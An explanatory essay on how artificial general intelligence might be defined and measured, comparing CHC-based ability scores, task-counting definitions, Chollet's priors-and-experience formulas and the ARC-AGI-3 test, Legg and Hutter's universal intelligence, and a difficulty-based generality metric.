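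### Dividing tasks by human ability

Psychologists have a more principled way of deciding when two tests measure the same thing. They give many tests to many people and see which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on the same ability, and adding a third vocabulary test doesn't add a new ability. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding these groups of tests, and CHC theory summarises about a century of research using it. This addresses the objection because the groups come from data rather than from the judgment of whoever is counting.

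But the data don't determine how finely to divide abilities. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Even the middle level has changed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes a table of 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, from McGrew's earlier work and explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that were physical or sensory.

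In that table, long-term storage and retrieval is a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as two, as later versions of the theory do. GPT-5 is weak at both, scoring 0 on one and 4 on the other. Counting them as one ability, scored at their average, and giving the resulting nine abilities equal weight would by itself raise GPT-5's total slightly, from 57% to about 61%.

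The weights are also equal only across the ten broad abilities. Within auditory processing, for instance, speech recognition is worth 4 points, the quality of the system's voice 3, and musical judgement 1. GPT-5 earned 6 of the 10 points because it did well at speech recognition and voice quality. If the five narrow auditory abilities had equal weights, it would have earned about 3.3.

Another difficulty is that psychologists found these groups by testing people, and abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in her head can almost certainly read a word problem, but a calculator can't. GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing and none for storing memories, which suggests that groups based on human abilities describe language models only roughly. Morris and colleagues had warned that psychological tests might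 not be valid for computers and said researchers should check this first.

Factor analysis could be applied to the machines themselves to group the tasks, but the groups would depend on which machines were in the sample. Chess programs and translators would produce different groups from language models, and the number of tasks a system can do would change when somebody else released a new system.

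There is a good reply to some of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, so it makes sense for them to divide tasks as human abilities divide, whether or not machine abilities divide the same way. The score therefore measures how closely a machine resembles people in breadth and skill, and a machine would get no credit for abilities that no human has, however wide their range.

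### Dividing tasks by purpose

A user might object that this is too complicated and that a task is just something a person wants done. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) defines a task in roughly this way, as a purpose together with a means of fulfilling it. This definition handles some of the awkward cases well. A minister who wants help with economic policy doesn't care whether her adviser is recommending or advising, so that counts as one task. People don't treat adding two to a number and adding three as separate goals, so addition doesn't split into infinitely many tasks.

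But one purpose can serve another. A man asks a language model to translate a letter because he wants to apply for a job in Lyon, and he wants the job because his daughter lives there. The model has translated a letter, helped with a job application and helped to reunite a family. All three descriptions are true, and it isn't clear which to use when counting tasks. They would give different counts over a year's use.

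The count would also depend on who the users were. Suppose a law firm buys team A's model and uses it only for contracts, while a school buys team B's model and uses it for everything from timetables to the Christmas play. If a system's tasks are the purposes people actually have for it, B's model is now more general than A's, although the two are still identical. The same problem arose when the count depended on what the designers had imagined.

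Someone could avoid this by considering the same group of users for both machines, or all the purposes that anyone might have. The first option is workable but requires choosing a group. The second allows any purpose, however contrived, such as adding exactly two on Monday.

The same work adds that a person who develops an AI for some purpose also decides whether it has fulfilled that purpose. If developers both name the tasks and judge the results, a system's breadth depends quite heavily on them, even though the definition doesn't refer to what they foresaw.

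### Who writes the list

All these ways of dividing tasks can give identical machines identical scores if the same list applies to every machine, so they answer the foresight objection. The scores are relative to a list, just as Hughes and colleagues' open-endedness is relative to an observer. That needn't be a fault, but it is a practical problem because different people would write different lists, often after seeing what current machines can do.

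People have long written lists of tasks that a generally intelligent machine should be able to do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to go into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a film and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. A language model without a body could do a fair part of Minsky's list, probably including office politics, but it fails the coffee test.

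Bodies make the largest difference. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind and not the body attached to it. Morris and colleagues don't require it either, though they allow that it makes a system more general. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory and reaches a very different formula. It uses five domains, four of them cognitive and one sensorimotor (perceiving and moving), and calculates generality as

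*G* = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

The sensorimotor domain counts for half of the total score and each of the four cognitive domains counts for one-eighth, so a system that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50%. The justification is that embodiment is central to human cognition. This is a respectable opinion, but someone who holds it has largely decided in advance how general a language model can be.

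People who agree on which abilities to test can still disagree about how to combine the scores. *Coherence based measure of AGI* recombines the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5 would get zero overall because of its score on long-term memory. The paper proposes combining a range of such means, from lenient to strict. This gives GPT-5 about 24% on the same ten abilities for which the paper reports an ordinary average of 58%.

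*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a balanced assessment of the psychological approach. CHC theory provides an anchor, because people who want a particular verdict on AI can't revise it to suit themselves. But they still choose the weights and decide how to adapt the human tests to machines and combine the scores, and these choices can decide the result. The paper recommends disclosing them. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose theirs and say that other weights could be reasonable.

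The people with the strongest interest in the result want different results. A company may want to announce AGI to investors and also persuade a regulator that its model is ordinary. Uuk and colleagues warn that if the law sets a threshold for the number of tasks or the quality of performance, companies could deliberately stay below it. Neither the company nor its critics can be left to write the list of tasks alone, which is presumably why Morris and colleagues wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to take part.

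Little had changed by September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition, and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester agreed that Huang had given no definition, but also criticised Marcus, who had helped write the definition with the ten abilities, for now arguing from a different list of ten requirements that he had drawn up for a bet.

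Fixing a list in advance would prevent that kind of argument, but it gives companies something to prepare for. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some companies train models on material very similar to the tests, and advise examiners to rephrase the questions. Examiners can follow this advice without considering a system's origins, since a model that fails when the wording changes can't really do the task. But a company could also build in a separate method for each published ability, as Sanghi and Dowe did for number sequences. Its system might then score 100% however the questions were phrased, yet be useless for anything that wasn't on the list. Someone who counts only tasks must either call that system generally intelligent or add new tasks after seeing the result, and the company would object that the test had changed.

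## Measuring how much of the answer was built in

A company that writes a separate method for every ability on a published list can get full marks without building a system that can handle new tasks. To catch this, an examiner would have to find out how much of each answer was built into the system. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which credits researchers for their chess programs, proposes a way to measure this. It is the most developed fix for the unforeseen-tasks definition, although it appeared four years before the *Noema* essay.

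Chollet starts from the observation that developers can "buy" skill for a system. According to ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop to run tests based on his ideas, they can do so with unlimited priors or unlimited training data, and this hides how well the system generalizes by itself. Priors are any relevant information a system holds before it starts learning a task. A chess program that comes with a table of good openings has priors for chess, and so does one that only knows the rules.

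### From none to extreme

A system generalizes when it handles new situations. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization if the situations are new to the system, and developer-aware generalization if they are also new to its developer. Suppose an engineer writes a rule about the shape of cats' ears into a program, trains it on photographs of cats and dogs, then tests it on other photographs. The share it gets right measures system-centric generalization, even if the rule helped. A measure of developer-aware generalization would not credit the program with what the engineer already knew about ears.

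Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalize:

- None: the system faces no uncertainty. One example is a tic-tac-toe program that searches every possible position, and another is a sorting procedure that somebody has proved correct for all lists.
- Local generalization, or robustness: the system handles new examples of a familiar task, as the cat-and-dog program does.
- Broad generalization, or flexibility: the system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A car that could drive itself anywhere would qualify, as would a robot that passed the coffee test.
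- Extreme generalization: the system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. Chollet's examples are people and possibly some other animals.

In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalization.

The sorting procedure will correctly sort lists that nobody has ever imagined, just as a pocket calculator will multiply numbers its designers never considered. Such cases are a problem for the unforeseen-tasks definition. On Chollet's scale, neither system generalizes at all, because its method was complete before it received any input.

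### The formulas

To quantify these ideas, Chollet imagines a system that practises a task, receives feedback, and finally produces a program for doing the task. An examiner then scores the program. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the process that produced it.

The formulas use algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string *x*, written H(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x* on a fixed reference machine. A million zeros have very low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. H(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y* as input.

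Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task to the required standard, and let *I*₀ be the system's initial state, meaning everything in it before training begins. Let *F* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training material. Chollet then defines three quantities:

- Priors: *P* = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *I*₀)] / H(*S*)
- Experience: *E* = the sum, over all training steps *t*, of [H(*S* | *I*ₜ) − H(*S* | *I*ₜ, *d*ₜ)] / H(*S*), where *I*ₜ is the system at step *t* and *d*ₜ is the data it receives then
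- Developer-aware generalization difficulty: *D* = H(*S* | *F*, *I*₀) / H(*S*)

Priors are the fraction of the solution that was already in the system. Experience is the fraction that the training data supplies, counting at each step only what the system doesn't already have. If the system forgets a fact and needs to be given it again, that fact counts twice, so experience can exceed 1. Difficulty is the fraction that can't be derived from the initial system and the training-time solution *F* together.

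Suppose a system is trained to double numbers below 100, but the exam also requires it to halve anything larger. The shortest program that does well in training is "double it". That program lacks the instruction to halve large numbers, and the missing instruction adds to the difficulty. If the exam required only doubling, the difficulty would be zero, because the same program would work there too.

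Chollet describes difficulty in prose as the fraction of the solution that the training-time solution "explained", but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. The formula must be what he meant, because he goes on to say that a difficult task requires behaviour in the exam that differs a lot from the simplest behaviour that works in training. The prose definition would give the highest difficulty to tasks whose solutions were entirely built in.

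The intelligence of a system is then, for each task,

skill × *D* / (*P* + *E*),

averaged over a scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration. The full version gives each task a weight, so that skill at one is comparable with skill at another. It also averages over the different courses of training that the system might receive, and a course that doesn't bring the system up to the required standard adds nothing. Chollet summarises the result as a rate at which a system turns priors and experience into new skills.

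### A solution of 100 bits

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and set the skill and its weight to 1. If the programmers build in the whole solution, priors are 1 and difficulty is 0, so the score is 0 however well the system does. Block's machine would get this score for conversation. If the programmers build in only part of the solution, the system can score more:

| Bits built in | Bits supplied by experience | Bits left unexplained | Score |
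|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 |

Building in more of the answer lowers the score twice, by making the task less difficult and by increasing the priors.

The numbers in the last two rows add up to 110 because experience and difficulty measure different things. Experience includes all the relevant information in the training data, which is 30 bits here. Difficulty takes into account only the information in the simplest program that fits the training data, which here captures 20 of those 30 bits. A learner that also uses the other 10 bits gets more out of the data than that program does.

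A score of 1.2 also leaves open where the rest of the solution came from, since the system began with 20 bits and received 30. A learner that uses no random numbers can't have created the other 50 bits. Anyone with its initial state and data could rerun the training and get the same program, so the program contains almost no information that wasn't in one or the other. If such a learner ends up with the shortest solution, its priors and experience must add up to at least about 1, and its score can't be much above 1. To reach 1.2, the system must have found a different program that also does the task, or guessed at random and been very lucky. A single run could give the same score in either case, which is a slight problem for a measure of intelligence.

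### What the developer knew drops out

Chollet's informal definition refers to situations the developer has encountered, which leaves it unclear whether team A encountered the tasks on its list by writing them down. The answer doesn't affect the formulas, which have terms for the system's initial state and its training but none for the developer. If an engineer thinks about a task for a year and nothing from that work ends up in the system, *I*₀ is the same as if the engineer had never considered the task. The two models therefore get the same score whether or not team A wrote its list.

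The formulas also handle the cases that the counterfactual version of the definition could not. Sentences from a folder of French translations count as information the system received, whether a team added the folder on purpose or downloaded it by accident. If thinking about translation led engineers to invent a general method of learning, the method would count as a prior for translation only to the extent that it shortened the remaining description of how to translate. If Sanghi and Dowe's program had somehow worked out how far Joe was from home, the fact that they had already solved the puzzle themselves would not have reduced its credit.

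So the formal measure avoids the foresight objection. But the website of Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, quotes his definition and says it means that a system can adapt to problems its creators "did not anticipate". This doesn't follow from the formulas, under which a system can score high on tasks its creators fully expected, provided they didn't build in the solutions.

Other recent wordings are closer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the 2019 work the idea of solving problems for which a system was "neither explicitly designed nor trained". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the foundation's newest test, uses the phrase "not specifically designed or trained for". But "explicitly" and "specifically" still refer to what people intended. If a solution got into a system unnoticed, the system still fits both descriptions, but the solution lowers its score.

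### Nobody can calculate the score

No program can work out the algorithmic complexity of every string. A computer can search for ever shorter programs that print a string, and each one it finds gives an upper bound on the complexity, but there is no general way to tell how far that bound is from the true value. Priors are even harder to measure because they depend on the difference between two complexities, and upper bounds on both reveal very little about that difference. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had met the same obstacle with a different measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which acknowledges that nobody can turn the measure directly into a test.

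The choice of reference machine also matters. On a machine with a single built-in command for playing chess well, the shortest solution to chess is a few bits long. Mathematicians have proved that switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. That amount is negligible for a string of a billion bits but could be much larger than a 100-bit solution. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two systems, though it reports that the ranking of simple systems wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

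Algorithmic complexity also doesn't account for running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is quite short, but its search would take longer than the sun will last. Unless the task includes a time limit, this program is close to the shortest solution, and a system with the rules of chess built in already contains most of it. Chollet knew that his measure left out computing time, energy and risk, and suggested that other versions could include them.

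*ARC-AGI-3* replaces the whole calculation with a count of actions. The system plays small puzzle games without instructions, and the examiner compares the number of actions it takes with the number a good human player needs. Thinking between moves isn't counted. If the person finishes a level in 10 actions and the system takes 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. The foundation chose this single number to represent data, time, computation and risk together. It is mainly a proxy for experience, since a system that needs fewer actions has seen less of the game before winning.

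This test's designers try to make priors equal rather than measure them. The games use only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early: objects persist, some shapes are inside others, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and green never means "go". A language model knows far more than this, but in principle the rest of its knowledge doesn't help.

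The designers also used program length to check that their games were different enough. They regarded two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This resembles a rule for telling tasks apart, which the attempts to count tasks lacked, but it is very lenient. Suppose each solution takes 400 lines, 360 of which are the same in both. One program for both games needs about 440 lines, which is only 45% shorter than 800, so the games count as distinct. If the separate solutions were the shortest possible, no joint program could be more than 50% shorter, because it would have to be at least as long as the longer of the two.

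### Choosing the scope

The score is an average over a set of tasks that somebody has to choose. Chollet chose the tasks within human experience because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points by eye but much worse at finding the longest one, although a computer scientist might regard the two problems as closely related.

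AI researcher Yann LeCun and several colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same premise, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They argue that a definition limited to human capabilities can't be general, and that one covering every possible problem conflicts with a theorem that no single method is best at all of them. People feel general, they write, "because we can't perceive our blind spots". They would drop the word "general" and judge systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks.

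Chollet could accept most of this. His measure also rewards efficient learning, and he doesn't claim that it covers every problem, so the disagreement is largely about whether "general" is a good name for competence across human tasks. But LeCun and his colleagues also want machines to learn to do things that people can't, and a measure restricted to human experience wouldn't count those.

A chosen scope has the same weakness as a chosen list of tasks, because an examiner can still raise the average by splitting a high-scoring task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues more specifically that Chollet's approach risks defining AGI so narrowly around one class of abstract puzzle that it measures only aptitude for those puzzles. This is a fair criticism of the tests. The formula allows any scope, including cooking and contract law, but nobody can calculate it, so the puzzles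 are the only version of the measure anyone has used.

### Is learning all there is to intelligence?

One can accept all the mathematics and still doubt that it describes intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, welcomes the attempt at a workable definition and agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. But one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, and the other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process.

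A doctor who can diagnose almost any illness might suffer an injury that leaves her unable to learn new skills. Most people would still call her intelligent when she works out what is wrong with a patient. On Chollet's account, her diagnoses show skill that intelligence produced earlier. This use of "intelligence" is coherent and suits the argument about credit, but it is narrower than ordinary usage.

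Chollet can reply that an unusual patient presents a new problem, so the doctor is adapting. This narrows the disagreement, but the examiner then has to decide which of the doctor's patients count as new tasks and which are further examples of an old one, and ordinary usage doesn't settle that either.

### Where a pretrained model starts

Chollet's formulas suit a system that begins untrained and then practises one task. A large language model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text, usually trained further, and then learns in context from a user's prompt. The formulas require an initial state, but they don't specify which of these stages come after it.

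The choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose again that a solution is 100 bits long. The untrained network and its learning code contain 5 bits, pretraining supplies 75, and the examples in the prompt supply 10. The simplest program that fits those examples explains 5 bits beyond whatever the initial state explains. With skill and its weight set to 1, the results are:

| Initial state | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
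|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After pretraining | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Priors and experience add up to 0.9 whether pretraining counts as one or the other, because its 75 bits just move between them. Difficulty is six times higher when pretraining counts as experience, because the untrained network explains much less of the solution than the finished model does. The difficulty would come back down if the training-time solution also had to fit the pretraining text, as one could argue it should if pretraining is part of training. But Chollet's training material consists of practice at the task, and most of the internet isn't practice at any particular task.

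The foresight objection also applies again if the measurement starts before pretraining. Suppose a third team downloads team A's finished model and submits it for examination unchanged. If each team's initial state is whatever that team began with, team A's model scores 1.00 and the third team's copy scores 0.17. The difference now comes from the model's history instead of what anyone imagined, but two identical machines still get different scores.

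Starting after pretraining avoids this, because identical models then have identical initial states. But it treats everything a model learned in pretraining as built in. People would score poorly under the same rule. A forty-year-old can learn to drive in a few dozen lessons partly because she already understands roads, machines and other people. That knowledge would count as priors, whereas it would count as experience if her initial state were her state at birth.

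ARC Prize in effect starts counting what was built into a model only after pretraining. Its official results for the ARC-AGI-3 test include only models that nobody has specially prepared for it. *ARC-AGI-3* compares such a model to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. The stated aim is to avoid measuring "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for these particular games. With a set of hand-built instructions and tools, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but with the same help it stayed at 0% on another game.

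Special preparation is harder to exclude when it may be inside the model. Chollet and colleagues saw this when they tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. They hadn't told the model which number meant which colour, or even what the test was, yet its reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. They concluded that the puzzles were well represented in what the model had learned. They couldn't determine whether this was accidental or intentional, or how much it had helped, which is the only one of these questions that matters under the 2019 formulas.

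The initial state is much clearer for CompressARC, a small system whose paper won third prize in the 2025 competition. It has no pretraining. Its 76,000 adjustable numbers start at random, and it trains only on the examples in the puzzle it is about to answer. So its experience of each puzzle is tiny, and its priors are whatever its designers built into the network's structure and training method. It solved about a fifth of the puzzles in the original test, far fewer than the best pretrained models, but it is much easier to tell how CompressARC solved them.

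### Chollet's position in 2025 and 2026

Chollet now rates some language models more highly than he used to. He and his colleagues think that a model that simply continues text can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. But reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before answering, and in *ARC-AGI-3* they credit these models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

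Chollet and colleagues' remaining objection is that these models' reasoning still depends on how well their pretraining covered the subject, whereas human reasoning is "not similarly bound to knowledge". They expect models to automate work reliably in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a model has enough knowledge and can check its answers. They also say AGI will need new ideas, including methods for separating knowledge from reasoning. The contrast with human reasoning seems overstated, because a person who knows no chemistry can't reason very far about it either, though she can perhaps start learning it from much less material than a model needs.

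They also quote a practical criterion that Chollet gave in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. They wrote in January 2026 that, by this standard, AGI had not arrived. Test designers might run out of ideas for such tasks only because they lack imagination, so running out would not prove that the criterion had been met, but in practice it may be the only sign anyone gets. Inventing new games was already often the hardest part of making the latest test.

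According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the leading models scored below 1% when that test came out in March 2026, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. To use the 2019 formulas to work out how much of such an improvement was due to a model's intelligence, someone would still have to know how much of the solutions was in the model before it saw the games.

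## Weighting tasks by simplicity or difficulty

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure depends only on how well a system does. It makes no reference to the system's designers, and it doesn't require anyone to know what was in the system beforehand. It covers every task that a computer could set, with more weight on the simpler ones, so nobody has to draw up a list of tasks.

*Universal Intelligence* starts from definitions by psychologists and condenses them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one simple example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right.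 With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The terms are:

- V(π, μ): the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
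- K(μ): the algorithmic complexity of the environment, in bits. (Chollet applies the same measure to solutions.)
- 2^(−K(μ)): the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The objection is reasonable, since people who set intelligence tests may prefer simple patterns partly because the answers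 are easy to mark.

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a chess specialist and a simple learner. (Ten bits is far too few for real chess, but it keeps the numbers readable.)

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing one button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Press two buttons in turn | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
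| Win at chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/8, or about 0.29, and the specialist scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action nine times out of ten.

The weights also help with the problem of telling tasks apart. If someone splits an environment into four versions, a program needs about two more bits to specify one of them, so each version gets about a quarter of the original weight and the total changes very little.

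Weighting tasks this way gives team A's model and team B's model the same score, regardless of what anyone foresaw. But it also gives full credit to a machine full of built-in answers. Legg and Hutter considered Block's machine and replied that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or by looking up answers in a gigantic table. Their approach therefore doesn't suit anyone who wants a definition of general intelligence to separate the machine's work from the programmers'.

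Nobody can calculate this score exactly either. *Universal Intelligence* suggests approximating it by generating random programs, using them as environments and averaging an agent's weighted scores. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building one was "not straightforward".

### Choosing the reference machine

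Universal intelligence depends on the reference machine, as Chollet's measure does. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 1 bit, and the two button games might take 9 and 10 bits. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the learner about 0.002.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's universal intelligence can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simple ones and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if the examiner uses the same reference machine as it does, but its score can be close to zero if the examiner uses a different one.

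The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first move, whatever it is, leads to the lowest possible reward forever and any other move leads to the highest. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that opens with any other move scores at least 0.99. Every other environment keeps 1% of its former weight, which is equivalent to making its program only about seven bits longer. The proof relies only on AIXI's first move, so it would work just as well against any other system whose first move is known.

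Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer can follow, including one of doing nothing, some reference machine brings the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently punishes any departure from the policy.

One alternative is to look for a kind of optimality that does not depend on the choice of reference machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but so does every other policy, because for each one there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals. A more useful property is that the average gap between an agent's performance and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero over time. AIXI lacks this property. BayesExp, another theoretical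 agent, has it on any reference machine, but only because it keeps trying actions that it expects to be disastrous. An agent can also qualify by falling into a trap where its actions no longer make any difference, because the best it could still achieve is then whatever it gets.

The obvious remedy is to require a natural reference machine, but nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable ranking of that kind exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short program, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. A limit of a few bits might also be too loose, given the effect that seven bits had on AIXI.

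These results don't show that every choice of machine is equally good. Leike and Hutter use contrived machines, which they themselves call unnatural. It would be hard to accuse an examiner of rigging the result if they picked a plain machine before seeing any of the systems. The score would still depend on that machine, much as a score on the ten abilities depends on who chose them.

### Success up to a level of difficulty

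A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter mention one with an elaborate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Simple environments can also be hard. The rules of Go, for example, can be learned in ten minutes, but the game is hard to play well. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) therefore arrange tasks by difficulty in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

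On one view, the term "general intelligence" conflates two properties, capability and generality. Capability is the level of difficulty a system can reach. Generality is how consistently it solves tasks below that level and fails at tasks above it. An assistant that could do a wide range of simple tasks and nothing else would be general but not very capable.

Let *h* be difficulty and ψ(*h*) the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. Then:

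- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*
- Spread: *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)
- Generality: 1/*S*

Suppose there are 100 tasks, spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 100, and one system solves the easiest 50. Its capability is 50. The integral of *h* from 0 to 50 is 1,250, so its spread is √(2,500 − 2,500) = 0 and its generality is infinite. A second system solves half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. Its capability is also 50, but the integral is now 2,500, so its spread is √(5,000 − 2,500) = 50 and its generality is 0.02. A third system solves only the hardest 50, and its spread is about 71. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also convert these results to a scale from −1 to +1, on which the three systems score +1, 0 and −1, whereas a plain count of tasks would give each of them 50%.

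Splitting tasks also distorts scores less here. If someone divides one of the easiest tasks into 98 tasks of the same difficulty, the system that solves every task at that level still solves them all, so its score doesn't change. High generality is also useful to a customer, because if a perfectly general system can do one task, it can do every easier one.

But a system that solved only the five easiest tasks would also be perfectly general by this measure. An evaluation therefore has to measure capability as well, and anyone who wants a single verdict still has to decide how much capability is enough.

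Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the formulas to results from people, animals and machines. Among them were these:

| Test | Who took it | What made an item difficult | Mean generality (−1 to +1) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | size of maze, number of dots and steps | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing a series of letters | 48 people, 12 programs | length and running time of a program for the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
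| Recognising distorted objects | people, macaques, neural networks | amount of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | similarity to other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |

The last column is relevant to an old claim by the psychologist Charles Spearman, that general ability shows itself less strongly in more able groups. If this held for the new measure, more capable individuals would be less general, and the correlations would be negative. Only the correlation for the irises was clearly negative. The 0.92 for object recognition isn't strong evidence against the claim because, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment itself may have produced it.

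The letter series are the most relevant to the argument about credit. Two of the programs relied on arithmetic progressions. They were very capable, solving some of the difficult series, but less general than most of the people because they failed on easy series with other patterns. Sanghi and Dowe's program, with its rules for a few favourite types of question, would presumably look similar. So the measure can reveal some kinds of narrowness without anyone reading the code, though not if a company had built in a separate method for every easy task.

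But each of these tests contains only one kind of task. A woman with perfect generality at mazes might be bad at every other kind of task. To measure general intelligence this way, an examiner would need a single scale of difficulty for tasks involving mazes, smells and contract law. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think such a universal scale may be possible, but they leave it for future research.

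### Who decides what is difficult?

The easiest way to measure a task's difficulty is to count how many test-takers fail it, but this makes a system's generality depend on who else took the test. If a company submitted a thousand copies of a program that solved only certain hard problems, those problems would look easy, and everyone who failed them would look less general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to measure difficulty from the task itself, for instance by the size of a maze.

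Difficulty measured this way no longer depends on the other test-takers, but someone still has to choose the measure. That choice can change the results substantially, as it did with the irises. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of questions a decision tree asks before it can classify a flower, the correlation changed from −0.32 to 0.11. The most capable program was now a linear discriminant, a much simpler method than the neural network that had previously ranked first. The most general program also changed.

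How hard a task is for people is a particularly doubtful guide to how hard it is for machines. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human competence as a landscape slowly flooding as computers improve. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and walking and social life on the peaks. People find walking easy and long multiplication hard, so a calculator's abilities look very uneven on a human scale. A toddler who can walk but can't add would look just as uneven on a scale based on calculators.

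A scale based on computation might be fairer to both. The people who took the letter test had a mean generality of 0.45 even though the difficulty scale came from programs rather than people, so the two kinds of difficulty agree at least roughly on that test. This is encouraging, but letter series are closer to computation than most things people do, so the agreement may not hold for other tasks.

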